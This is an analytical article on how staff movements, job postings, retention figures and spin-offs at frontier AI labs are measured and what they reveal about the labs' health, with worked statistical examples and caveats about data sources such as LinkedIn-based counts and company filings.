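# Hiring, job postings and spin-off companies as indicators of health at frontier AI labs

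## What outsiders watch at AI labs, and why

Frontier AI labs are the companies, or divisions of larger companies, that train the most capable general AI models. Five of them dominate the data on staffing. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta has its own AI division. The fifth is the lab that Elon Musk and eleven co-founders started as xAI. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took it over in February 2026. It became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, and in October Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Because of these changes, a careless staff count will record a departure when an employee's online profile switches from "xAI" to "SpaceX", even though the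 employee never left.

The list of frontier AI labs varies by source. Zeki Data, a British data firm whose figures appear in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), tracks research and engineering staff at ten companies. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers four labs and gives no figures for Meta.

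Investors, governments, journalists and job seekers all want to know how these labs are doing, but the labs disclose little. OpenAI is still private. It filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but the filing is confidential, so outsiders cannot read it. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Alphabet and Meta are public companies, but they report to shareholders on their whole business, and the AI lab is only one part of it.

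OpenAI's British subsidiary publishes accounts, which are fairly typical of what official figures offer. In *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, Ingham (2026) uses them to report an average of 110 staff and total staff costs of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards. These totals don't show how many of the staff are researchers or salespeople, or which teams people are trying to join or leave.

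Anthropic recently became the exception. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public, and its shares began trading in November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing listed Anthropic's workforce as roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026.

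Outsiders study staffing partly because careers pages are open to everyone and many employees publish their job histories on LinkedIn. The better reason is that few people know how to direct the training of a frontier model. As Axios noted in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, their value goes beyond papers and code to their judgment about which ideas to pursue, their experience running enormous experiments, and their ability to attract other scientists. When such people change employers, they take all of this with them, and the move is usually public within days.

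### Four meanings of health

A talent indicator is any number drawn from hiring, departures, job postings or company founding that people use to judge a lab. "Health" is a vague word, so a talent indicator might be evidence about at least four different things.

One thing outsiders watch is a lab's research capacity, its ability to build and improve models. This depends on both people and computing power. If a few researchers matter far more than the rest, total headcount is a poor guide even to what the people contribute.

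Outsiders also watch a lab's commercial condition, including its revenue, costs, customers and access to capital. Where proper accounts exist, they are better evidence of this than staffing. Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier, so outsiders don't need to guess its sales from job postings. They still have to guess OpenAI's sales or rely on leaks.

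Outsiders also watch staff confidence, meaning whether employees believe in the lab's leadership and prospects. Departure counts capture this only in part, since people who have lost confidence can stay and argue. In October 2026, Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* described elite researchers leading a rebellion within their own companies.

Safety posture, finally, is how much priority a lab gives in practice to preventing harm from its models. It shows in whom the lab employs, which tests it runs and which models it holds back. A lab's formal rules also matter, but they are distinct from its practice. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a company that the law requires to balance profit against a stated public purpose. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic generally has the authority to elect a majority of its board.

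These conditions can move in opposite directions, as they did at xAI in March 2026, when no single grade for "health" would have described the lab. Early that month Denain and Hutcheson found it advertising three jobs in selling to governments, two of them based in London and Dubai, and 27 in human data, the work of labelling and writing examples for a model to learn from. A reader of the careers page alone would have seen a lab looking for customers and building up its supply of training material. By March 16 only two co-founders remained, and Musk had admitted that the company "wasn't built right" and was rebuilding it from the ground up, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*. By March 28 the founding research team had left, including all eleven of Musk's co-founders, according to The Next Web (2026). The lab still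 had SpaceX's money and its Colossus supercomputer, with more than 200,000 Nvidia chips.

A milder case occurred at OpenAI in August 2026. *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, relayed a Bloomberg report that, according to an internal memo, annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen more than 20% from June to July. In one week of August, Brad Lightcap, for years the chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer for about eight months, announced that they were leaving. Anyone who took Dresser's exit as a sign of weak sales would have been wrong, at least about July.

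### Moves, postings and new companies

Outsiders draw on three kinds of record. The first is arrivals and departures, which are useful because they have already happened, but they come without reasons. Axios found quite different events in one busy stretch of June 2026: two famous researchers left Google DeepMind for rivals, Nvidia took on the team of a start-up called Essential AI, and there was an unexplained exit from OpenAI. Axios regarded the Nvidia deal as the kind of consolidation to expect among start-ups. A simple count of moves would not distinguish between these events.

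Job postings show whom a lab intends to hire. Denain and Hutcheson acknowledge that one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. But postings can reveal details of plans that a lab has not announced. An advertisement for a camera software engineer suggests a device with a camera. Coverage is patchy. For example, Google's existing sales force sells Gemini, so DeepMind's own careers page lists almost no sales jobs, and the low count is uninformative.

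The third record is of spin-offs, independent companies founded by people who recently worked at a frontier lab. Founders have chosen to start a company over staying at the lab, and usually over joining a rival, so a spin-off seems to be strong evidence of how they saw their old employer. Founders also need investors. When David Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round, according to Nolan. When investors are offering sums like that, the number of spin-offs depends on the funding available as well as on how researchers feel about their jobs.

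Anthropic began as a spin-off. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021, as the Washington Examiner recounts in *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Staffing data from the time would have shown seven departures and one small new company. Five years later Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue, as Dina reported. The departures were hardly an early sign of commercial failure at OpenAI, which was valued at $852 billion in June 2026. They mattered because of what the seven went on to build, which a head count could not have shown.

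### Stock, flow and timing

A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is what comes in or goes out over a period. Headcount is a stock. Hires and departures are flows, and simple bookkeeping connects them:

headcount at the end = headcount at the start + arrivals − departures

Anthropic's headcount grew from 940 to 5,300 over 21 months, so about 4,360 more people joined than left, but these figures don't show how many left. The growth would be the same if 4,400 people had joined and 40 had left, or if 6,000 had joined and 1,640 had left, although Anthropic would be a very different place to work in each case.

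Hiring and departure figures can be just as misleading without headcount. If a hypothetical lab averages 1,000 staff over a year, loses 100 people and grows by 1,100, it must hire 1,200, so its ratio of arrivals to departures is 12 to 1. If growth slows to 100 people, with the same average staff and number of departures, the lab hires 200 and the ratio drops to 2 to 1, even though nobody has become more likely to quit. The ratio equals 1 + g/e, where g is net growth and e is departures, each as a share of average headcount. Zeki Data measured a roughly sixfold fall in the ratio at Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2026, but the ratio alone is not enough to tell whether more people were leaving or the lab was growing more slowly.

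The number of open roles is also a stock, since it includes every listing still up, however old. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a small job-alert service, listed 749 open roles at OpenAI on August 21, 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been up for 3.2 years, but it counts the same in the total as a job OpenAI posted the day before. FirstIn attributes such old listings to a high bar, the wrong pay or candidates saying no. A standing advertisement that a lab uses to hire repeatedly would look the same from outside.

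Timing is the other complication. A leading indicator changes before the condition it is supposed to track, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Postings normally come before hires, while online profiles lag the job moves they record because people don't update them right away. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the condition in question. A resignation lags the loss of confidence behind it, perhaps by many months, but may well lead a drop in research output. Sales postings can lead revenue, because new salespeople should bring in more of it later, or lag it, because companies also advertise for salespeople when revenue is already climbing. Denain and Hutcheson read the sharp rise in sales openings at Anthropic and OpenAI as a response to revenue growth.

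### When a number is informative

An indicator is informative only if the number outsiders see is much more likely when the lab is in one condition than when it is in another. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. The odds you should give the first condition after seeing the number are the odds you gave it before, multiplied by this ratio.

Some invented figures show how much more an observer can learn from a mass departure than from a single one. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a lab's research is in trouble at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then a co-founder leaves. If that happens within a year at 60% of troubled labs and 40% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, so the chance of trouble rises only to about 27%. Now suppose instead that nearly every co-founder leaves within months, and that this happens at 10%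 of troubled labs and 0.5% of sound ones. This is unlikely at either kind of lab, but the likelihood ratio is 20, so the chance of trouble rises from 20% to about 83%.

Fortune (2026) drew much the same distinction in February, when half of xAI's founding team had left. High turnover was common among AI labs, but the scale of it at xAI was unusual. Some of the individual exits had innocent explanations, with one co-founder leaving to launch a venture capital firm and another for health reasons. SpaceX had also just absorbed the company, which could explain the whole pattern. Mass departures are much more likely at a troubled lab than at a sound, stable one. But the relevant comparison for xAI was with a sound lab that had just changed owners, and it is far less clear that mass departures are much more likely at a troubled lab than at a lab in that position.

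Departure totals can also combine management's decisions with employees' own. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on xAI's Grok models left after the takeover, through layoffs, firings and voluntary exits. Without a breakdown, the figure is decent evidence about the size of the team but poor evidence about its morale.

Rivals' offers also make departures harder to interpret. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people had left for reasons including low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the lure of shares in companies about to go public. A big enough offer draws people out of sound and troubled labs alike, which pushes the likelihood ratio back towards 1.

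Several exits together are also weaker evidence than they look, because departures at this level are seldom independent. As Axios pointed out, one major exit can set off others. If five departures were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 7.6, which would raise the observer's estimated chance of trouble from one in five to roughly two in three. But if four of the five people left to keep working with the fifth, their departures are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and the estimate should still be somewhere near 27%.

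## How staff moves are counted from online profiles, press reports and filings

Most published figures on who is joining and leaving AI labs come from the job histories that people post online, mostly on LinkedIn. Data firms copy these histories in bulk, clean them, and sell them or use them in their own reports. Other counts come from lists of moves reported in the press. Company filings sometimes give an official headcount, which outsiders can compare with the count from online profiles.

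### From a profile to a counted move

Academic papers tend to describe the process in more detail than data firms do. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records from the data firm Revelio Labs to trace how AI workers moved between companies from 2010 to 2022. They found that a company's position in this network was weakly associated with its later market value. They did not study AI labs specifically, but anyone who counts moves between labs has to make the same decisions.

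A raw record holds a job title, an employer, start and end dates, and sometimes a description of the work. Li and colleagues machine-translated foreign-language records into English. They then matched each employer to its ultimate parent company, so a job at DeepMind counted as a job at Alphabet.

The study classified a job as an AI job if its title or description contained any of 213 AI-related terms. It treated jobs with no usable text as non-AI jobs.

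The study defines a move as two consecutive jobs in one person's history at companies with different ultimate parents. It dates each move by the year the new job began and counts it as an AI move if the job the person left was an AI job, whatever the new one was. It then totals the moves from each company to each other company by year. It includes only moves between publicly traded companies within the same region (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

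Under Li and colleagues' rules, a hypothetical engineer who went from Google to DeepMind in 2018, left DeepMind in November 2020 and started at OpenAI in January 2021 would count as making no moves. The first change doesn't count because Google and DeepMind have the same parent, and the second doesn't count because OpenAI is a private company. If OpenAI had been public, the second change would have counted as one move in 2021, although the engineer left DeepMind in 2020.

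These choices are reasonable for a study of 23,596 public companies, but they mean the results don't cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private throughout the period, or xAI, which did not exist yet.

### Which companies and which jobs

The two data firms that people quote most on AI labs, SignalFire and Zeki Data, cover groups of very different sizes. SignalFire is a venture capital firm that uses its data to help its portfolio start-ups hire. Its *State of Talent Report* (2026) draws on a platform that tracks more than 650 million people. Zeki covers a far smaller group, and it gave Nolan its coverage rules for that group.

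| | Li and colleagues | SignalFire | Zeki Data, via Nolan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23,596 public companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere | Ten companies |
| Staff | Jobs that match an AI keyword | All functions, including finance, legal and recruiting | 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | Separate | Separate |
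| Meta's AI staff | Part of Meta | Left out | Included |

SignalFire counts a salesperson who leaves Anthropic as a departure, but Zeki doesn't track sales staff. This difference matters more as the labs grow into ordinary large companies. SignalFire found that 9.2% of staff at the six labs it studied worked in human resources and recruiting, and another 5.1% in finance. An exit rate that covers all staff could rise because recruiters were leaving, even if the research teams stayed intact.

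Zeki also leaves out managers, executives and interns. Leaving out interns makes sense, because each summer intern adds one arrival and one departure within a few months. If a lab hires 300 permanent staff and loses 100, its ratio of arrivals to departures is 3. Counting 100 summer interns as both arrivals and departures would lower the ratio to 2, even though the lab hired and lost the same number of permanent staff.

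The effect of leaving out managers is harder to judge. A research engineer who becomes a manager drops out of Zeki's group while staying at the company, and unless Zeki checks for this, the promotion will look like a departure. But a rule against counting executives would presumably miss one of the most prominent exits of 2026, that of Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, who left in August after 27 years at Google.

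In its annual report, Zeki Data (2025) covers a much larger population, which it calls the "Top 800,000 Talent in AI". Any selection of "top" people probably favours those with a public record, such as published papers, over engineers whose best work stayed inside a company.

### Late updates and missing profiles

Some people update their online profile on their first day in a new job, and others do it a year later or never. When someone moves from one lab to another, a single edit usually ends the old job and adds the new one. Until that edit, the old lab's headcount is one too high, the new lab's is one too low, and the move is missing from the count. These errors are largest in the most recent figures, because people have had the least time to update their profiles.

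Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how long the problem can last. Their records ran to 2024, but they stopped the analysis at 2022 because coverage of job moves deteriorated after that. Late updating would produce this pattern, but so could a change in how Revelio gathered its data. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) built a similar network of AI workers from more than 460 million Revelio records and went one year further, to 2023. Neither cut-off measures the delay in months. Both teams used Revelio data, so they probably miss many of the same people, and agreement between them would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

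Figures for the current quarter deserve some suspicion if careful researchers discard the last two years of a database. Zeki compiled its data in August 2026 but gave a ratio for the third quarter, which ends on September 30. Its delay in recording moves can't be zero, but it may well be shorter than Revelio's, because a firm that follows 20,900 people can check on each of them far more often than one that follows hundreds of millions.

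Late profile updates probably hide more departures than arrivals, which would inflate the ratio of arrivals to departures. A new hire at a famous lab has good reason to announce the move, but someone who leaves to rest or to start a company in secret may still appear as an employee for months. So may someone waiting out a non-compete agreement, which bars a person from joining a rival for a time. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were already using strict non-competes to keep elite AI researchers.

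When leavers update their profiles more slowly than new hires, the ratio of hires to departures can be badly overstated even if the headcount is nearly right. Suppose a lab starts the year with 1,000 people, hires 300 and loses 100, so it ends with 1,200 and its true ratio is 3. If 90% of the new hires but only 60% of the leavers have updated their profiles by the time of the count, a data firm will find 270 arrivals and 60 departures. That gives a ratio of 4.5, which is 50% too high. The firm's headcount will be 1,210, which is less than 1% too high, because the 30 missed arrivals offset most of the 40 missed departures.

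Retention rates based on online profiles come out too high, because a leaver who hasn't updated their profile looks like someone who stayed. SignalFire's 2025 report ranked Anthropic first in the industry for retention, according to Fortune. A ranking like that still holds if leavers from every lab update equally late, but a lab whose contracts keep leavers quiet for longer will look better than it should compared with the others.

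This problem is more permanent in Li and colleagues' method. They count a move only when there is a next job, so a researcher who retires or never lists another employer is never counted as having left.

Some people have no public profile, so counts of headcount, arrivals and departures are all too low. Ratios are less affected, as long as joiners and leavers are equally likely to be missing. Missing profiles can also distort comparisons between labs. If a fifth of the researchers at one lab have no profile, and a twentieth at another, the first lab will look smaller than it is relative to the second. Li and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may represent companies, sectors and countries unevenly. A different error occurs when someone takes down their profile on joining a secretive lab, because a database that keeps the last known version will still show the old job.

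### Vague titles and company names

OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". Someone with that title could design training runs for new models or keep the billing system working.

A keyword search finds nothing about AI in those four words. If the profile doesn't describe the work, Li and colleagues' rules classify the job as non-AI, which lowers the count of AI workers. The rules also classify each move by the job the person left. Suppose a machine learning engineer leaves Amazon for a lab that uses this title. The move counts as an AI move because the Amazon title names the field. If the same engineer leaves the lab a year later, that move counts as non-AI. Under these rules, such a lab would appear to take in AI workers and hardly ever lose them.

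Zeki takes the opposite approach and counts members of technical staff. This avoids leaving out researchers who hold that title, but it inflates the count by the number who do ordinary software work. The error will be larger at labs that use the title freely than at labs with more specific titles, which makes labs harder to compare.

Staff are harder to count when an AI lab is part of a larger company. SignalFire left out Meta's AI division because LinkedIn does not list it separately from the rest of Meta, so a researcher who moves there from OpenAI leaves the set of labs SignalFire tracks. Zeki does give figures for Meta, but if it identifies AI staff by job title across the whole company, it will also count machine learning engineers who work on advertising or on ranking posts, and so overstate the size of Meta's AI effort.

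Google DeepMind has its own company page but is also part of Alphabet, so any rule for counting its staff moves will produce some errors. Counting only moves between parent companies misses all transfers within Alphabet, including some important ones. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Some went to work on Gemini and some to Isomorphic Labs, a separate Alphabet company that develops drugs. These moves are better evidence of DeepMind's research direction than most resignations are.

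Analysts who treat DeepMind as a separate employer from the rest of Google risk counting moves that never happened. In April 2023 Google merged its other main AI research group, Google Brain, into DeepMind. Brain's researchers could then change "Google" to "Google DeepMind" on their profiles while doing the same work, and a naive count would include each of them as a new hire. In that same quarter, the second of 2023, Zeki measured about 12 arrivals for every departure at DeepMind, and the steep fall it reports starts from that figure. Zeki may have corrected for the merger, but if it didn't, some of the fall is due to the merger.

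Once a data firm records SpaceX as xAI's parent, the parent-company rule removes the false departures caused by the takeover. It also removes any real transfers, such as an AI researcher's move to rocket work.

Starting from a fixed list of people and finding out where each of them is now avoids some of these difficulties. Zeki did this with the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. The denominator is known, and nobody has to guess from a job title whether a person does research. However, this only works for groups that somebody has already listed, and people who wrote a famous paper get more job offers than most people.

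### Counting from the news

Press-based counts start from announcements and news stories. They are quick, because a well-known researcher's move is often public before the new job begins, and they can include people without an online profile. Reporters may also find out why someone left.

Reporters write about people readers may have heard of. Axios's coverage of the June 2026 departures centred on Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design on which ChatGPT is built), and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. An engineer who has spent four years making training runs more reliable can leave the same week without any coverage, even if that departure harms the lab more than the loss of some of its famous researchers.

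Press reports mostly cover the departures of well-known staff, so press totals are far too low and make labs with many well-known staff look worse. Suppose two labs have 1,000 staff each and both lose 10% of them in a year. Reporters follow 50 people at the first lab and five at the second. If those people leave at the same rate as everyone else, a count from news stories will show about five departures from the first lab and one or none from the second.

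The number of reported moves depends heavily on who does the searching. Keenable runs an automated service that answers questions by compiling web pages. Its *The talent war runs one way* (2026) lists 14 moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 27, 2026. *Google DeepMind is the biggest donor in the frontier talent shuffle* (2026), also from Keenable, covers only six more days but lists 36. A third Keenable page, *Talent flows out of Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab*, lists 29. Keenable does not check these software-compiled pages, so they are not evidence of who moved where, but they do show how unstable such totals are. It is very unlikely that 22 researchers changed labs in six days. The differences more plausibly come from which labs the software included, which articles it found and how much confirmation it required.

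### What company filings add

An employer can count its staff from its payroll, so the headcount in its filing is a good test of profile data. If a data firm found 4,500 accurate profiles of people who worked at Anthropic on September 30, 2026, it would have covered about 85% of the 5,300 employees in the company's filing.

The filing also allows a rough check on Zeki's growth estimate. Anthropic's headcount grew about 169% a year from the end of 2024 to September 2026. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew 152% a year, over a period that seems to go back to 2022. The figures cover different people and years, but they are close enough to suggest that Zeki's count is not wildly wrong about Anthropic's size.

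A profile count can match the official headcount even if it miscounts arrivals and departures, because the errors can cancel out. A company could settle this by reporting in a filing how many people left. US securities rules call for the number of employees where it is material to investors, but they do not require every company to publish a turnover rate. EconoTimes's summary of Anthropic's filing gives figures for headcount, revenue and pay, but not for attrition. Profiles can't supply the pay figures, which show personnel expenses of $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier.

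Filings are less useful for labs inside larger companies. A company-wide headcount for SpaceX would combine xAI's researchers with people who build rockets. The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary give only the average headcount for the year, so comparing them with online profiles would require counting profiles in Britain month by month.

People sometimes infer more from headcount than it shows. In November 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based this on the company's youth and rapid growth, and argued that so many recent hires could strain a company that presents itself as mission-driven.

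A median tenure of nine months is not evidence that people are leaving Anthropic, because fast growth alone would produce about the same figure. If Anthropic grew at a steady percentage rate between the two dates in its filing, it doubled in size about every 8.4 months. If nobody left, half the staff would have joined within the past 8.4 months. Departures would make the median tenure shorter, while growth by a constant number of people each month would make it longer, at nearly 13 months.

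## Retention rates

Median tenure depends heavily on how fast a company has grown. A retention rate, the share of a group of hires still employed after a stated time, avoids that problem because later hires are not part of the group. The usual period is two years. If a lab hired 200 people in 2022 and 150 of them were still there two years after they joined, its two-year retention rate for that group is 75%.

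The most widely quoted retention figures for AI labs come from SignalFire (2025), a report on tech hiring published that May. Of the hires it covered, Anthropic had kept 80% for two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

### From two-year retention to yearly exits

Companies usually quote turnover by the year. Converting a two-year rate into a yearly one requires an assumption about when people leave, and the simplest is that everyone has the same chance of leaving, q, in each year. A share of 1 − q then remains after one year and (1 − q)² after two, so

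q = 1 − √(two-year retention)

If Anthropic keeps 80% of its hires for two years and the same share leaves each year, annual retention is the square root of 0.80, or 0.894, so about 10.6% leave each year. Out of 100 hires, about 89 remain after one year and 80 after two.

| | Two-year retention | Implied share leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
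| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

An exit rate is usually a year's departures divided by average headcount, rather than by headcount at the start of the year. This calculation gives slightly higher figures, such as 20% instead of 18% for OpenAI.

But the chance of leaving may not be constant. Anthropic's retention would also be 80% if 4% of hires left in their first year and about 17% of the rest left in their second. In that case, a lab with 80% of its staff in their first year and the others in their second would have an exit rate of about 6.5%, well below the 11% in the table.

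Meta's figure is the least useful of the four because it covers the whole company, and its AI researchers may have left at a different rate from other staff. It also counts layoffs as departures, and Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, noted that only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper on Llama, Meta's language model, still worked there in August 2025. At the company-wide rate, about eight should have stayed, and the chance of three or fewer staying would be under 1%. These researchers were unusually attractive to rivals, so their departures don't give a rate for the whole AI division either.

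### How the definition changed

SignalFire's May 2025 report gives the share of "employees hired at least 2 years ago", or by about May 2023, who completed a second year. Nolan's Fortune article, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (2025), instead gave Anthropic "an 80% retention rate for employees hired over the last two years", which would cover people who joined after about May 2023. Almost nobody could belong to both groups.

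The change also affects what the 80% figure means. People hired over the last two years include some who started last month and have had little time to leave. If hiring is even over the two years and 10.6% leave annually, about 90% of them will still be there at the end. About 21% would have to leave each year to bring the figure down to 80%. If Fortune's wording is correct, Anthropic is losing people about as fast as SignalFire found Meta was.

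Jackson came closer to the original, describing the Anthropic group as people hired between 2021, when the company was founded, and early 2023. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and SignalFire's wording sets no earliest hiring date, so the DeepMind group could include people who joined long before companies were competing for staff to build chatbots.

SignalFire itself added to the confusion. In January 2026 it advertised an article on what start-ups could learn from "Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate" without mentioning in the blurb when those people had joined. SignalFire is an investor that promotes its data platform as an advantage over other investors, so it has a reason to publicise striking results, though not necessarily to get them wrong. The 2025 report's opening summary refers to Anthropic's "80% retention dominance", although Anthropic led DeepMind by only two percentage points.

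### How much could be luck

The report gives percentages but no group sizes. Headcounts from the time suggest some of the groups were small. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people at the start of 2023 to 300 late in the year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic therefore probably had around 150 employees in the spring of 2023, when the last people in SignalFire's group were joining.

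With 150 hires, Anthropic's 80% retention rate means that 30 people left. At DeepMind's rate, 33 would have left, so three more departures would have erased Anthropic's lead.

The standard way to express this is a margin of error. If each of n hires independently has a probability p of staying, the observed share will be within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p about 95% of the time. For p = 0.80 and n = 150, the margin is 6.4 percentage points. SignalFire was trying to count everyone, not to draw a sample, but luck still comes into it. One person's partner gets a job in another city and another person's doesn't, and in a small group a few such accidents move the percentage.

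The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is therefore not evidence that Anthropic was better at keeping people. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much harder to attribute to chance. If OpenAI's group had 400 people, its margin of error was 4.6 points, and the margin for the gap (the square root of the sum of the two companies' squared margins) is about 8 points. That puts the gap between 5 and 21 points. Even if Anthropic's group had only 85 people, the range would still exclude zero.

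These calculations treat departures as independent, but colleagues often leave together. If, as an extreme case, people at both labs stayed or left in groups of three, Anthropic's 150 hires would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones. The margin of error for the gap would grow to about 14 points, just enough for the range to include zero. OpenAI probably lost early hires faster than Anthropic, but the data aren't conclusive.

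The group sizes are uncertain. Beeble, a company blog, cites a count by the data firm Live Data Technologies of about 1,000 OpenAI employees in January 2023, well over twice The Information's figure for the following month. Beeble is a weak source, but if the firm did find that many profiles, many people who listed OpenAI as their employer were not on its staff. Some of them may have been contractors. SignalFire also relies on LinkedIn profiles, so it may have counted some of the same people, and contractors often leave within two years because their contracts end.

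### A different count of OpenAI's early staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the company signed an open letter supporting him. The letter gave outsiders an unusually complete list of OpenAI's employees at that time. Live Data Technologies tracked the 702 signers for Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* and found that only 41 of them, or about 6%, had left by September 2024.

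Six percent in ten months is about 7% a year, far below the 18% implied by SignalFire's figure. A higher departure rate among employees who didn't sign could explain some of the gap, but not all of it. OpenAI had only about 770 employees at the time, so roughly 68 didn't sign. Even if all of them had left by September 2024, the overall yearly rate would have been about 17%.

Late profile updates probably explain part of the difference. The groups also differ. SignalFire followed people through their first two years, when they may discover that a job doesn't suit them, while the signers included people who had been at OpenAI for much longer. The signers had also just watched their colleagues unite behind Altman, which may have made them less inclined to leave. These explanations don't establish which rate is more accurate, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat 67% as a fixed trait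 of OpenAI.

A lab could also lose many of its leaders while its overall turnover stayed low. By September 2024, only three of OpenAI's 11 co-founders remained, and one of those was on leave.

### Whether early hires resemble later ones

Newer figures are scarce. SignalFire (2026) gives no retention rates for the labs. Gergely (2026) reported in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* that Anthropic still had the highest two-year retention in SignalFire's data, and called this consistent with the 2025 results. The Zeki Data figures in Fortune (2026) are more recent, but they compare arrivals with departures, so they can't replace a retention rate.

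Anthropic has also grown too fast for a two-year retention rate to cover most of its workforce. Anyone with two years' service in September 2026 was among the roughly 940 employees it had in late 2024, so at least 82% of the 5,300 staff that EconoTimes reported had not been there long enough to be counted. If SignalFire's group had 150 people and 120 of them stayed, those 120 would make up about 2% of Anthropic's current staff, even if none had left since.

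*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that junior people made up a smaller share of new technical hires than before. According to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), that share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, and technical staff fell from 61% of all employees to 56%.

The shift away from technical jobs probably matters little for retention. SignalFire found that about 9% of engineers at 12 large technology companies left each year, compared with about 13% of sales and design staff. If those rates applied at Anthropic, moving from 61% technical staff to 56% would raise its exit rate by 0.2 percentage points. The effect of hiring fewer juniors is harder to predict, because experienced people may be more settled but also get better offers.

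People's reasons for joining could matter far more. Anthropic had fewer than 100 people in 2022, having split from OpenAI over safety, but by 2026 it was one of the most valuable companies in the world. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has reportedly warned staff that more and more people are there for the money and not the mission (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026). If Amodei is right, newer hires may be quicker to leave when a rival offers more money.

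Several prominent people left other companies in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng had become the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines, a well-funded AI start-up, within a year. That is a serious loss for a young company, but we can't calculate its staff retention rate, let alone the industry's, from a handful of founders.

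### Why people stay

SignalFire attributed Anthropic's retention to its culture, including the freedom it gives researchers and career paths that don't force them into management. Amodei attributed it to the company's mission. In an interview that Jackson quotes, Amodei refused to match Meta's pay offers and said some employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Both explanations are plausible, but Amodei was recruiting at the time, and SignalFire's figures don't measure job satisfaction.

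DeepMind had almost the same retention under different conditions. Nolan reported that the company was enforcing non-compete clauses of six to 12 months on some AI researchers, who kept their normal salaries during that time. Such clauses discourage people from leaving and can also hide departures. If every leaver waited a full year before updating their profile, DeepMind's 78% would be the share still working there after one year, and its true two-year rate would be about 61%. Only some researchers had these clauses, so the real error must be much smaller, but an error of two or three points would make the comparison with Anthropic meaningless.

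Pay can also raise retention rates. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, along with equity increases of $20 million or more, to stop staff from joining Safe Superintelligence, the company started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. A researcher who accepts such an offer counts as retained, just like one who never considered leaving. Rising share prices have a similar effect, because employees who leave early may forfeit unvested stock.

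Finally, some people stay because they can't find a better job. Technology hiring fell sharply in early 2023, when many of the people in SignalFire's groups were in their first two years. A weak market is unlikely to have kept a leading AI researcher from leaving, but it could easily have kept a recruiter or a designer in place, and SignalFire counted them all equally. This would have raised retention at every lab, so it casts more doubt on the 80% figure than on Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

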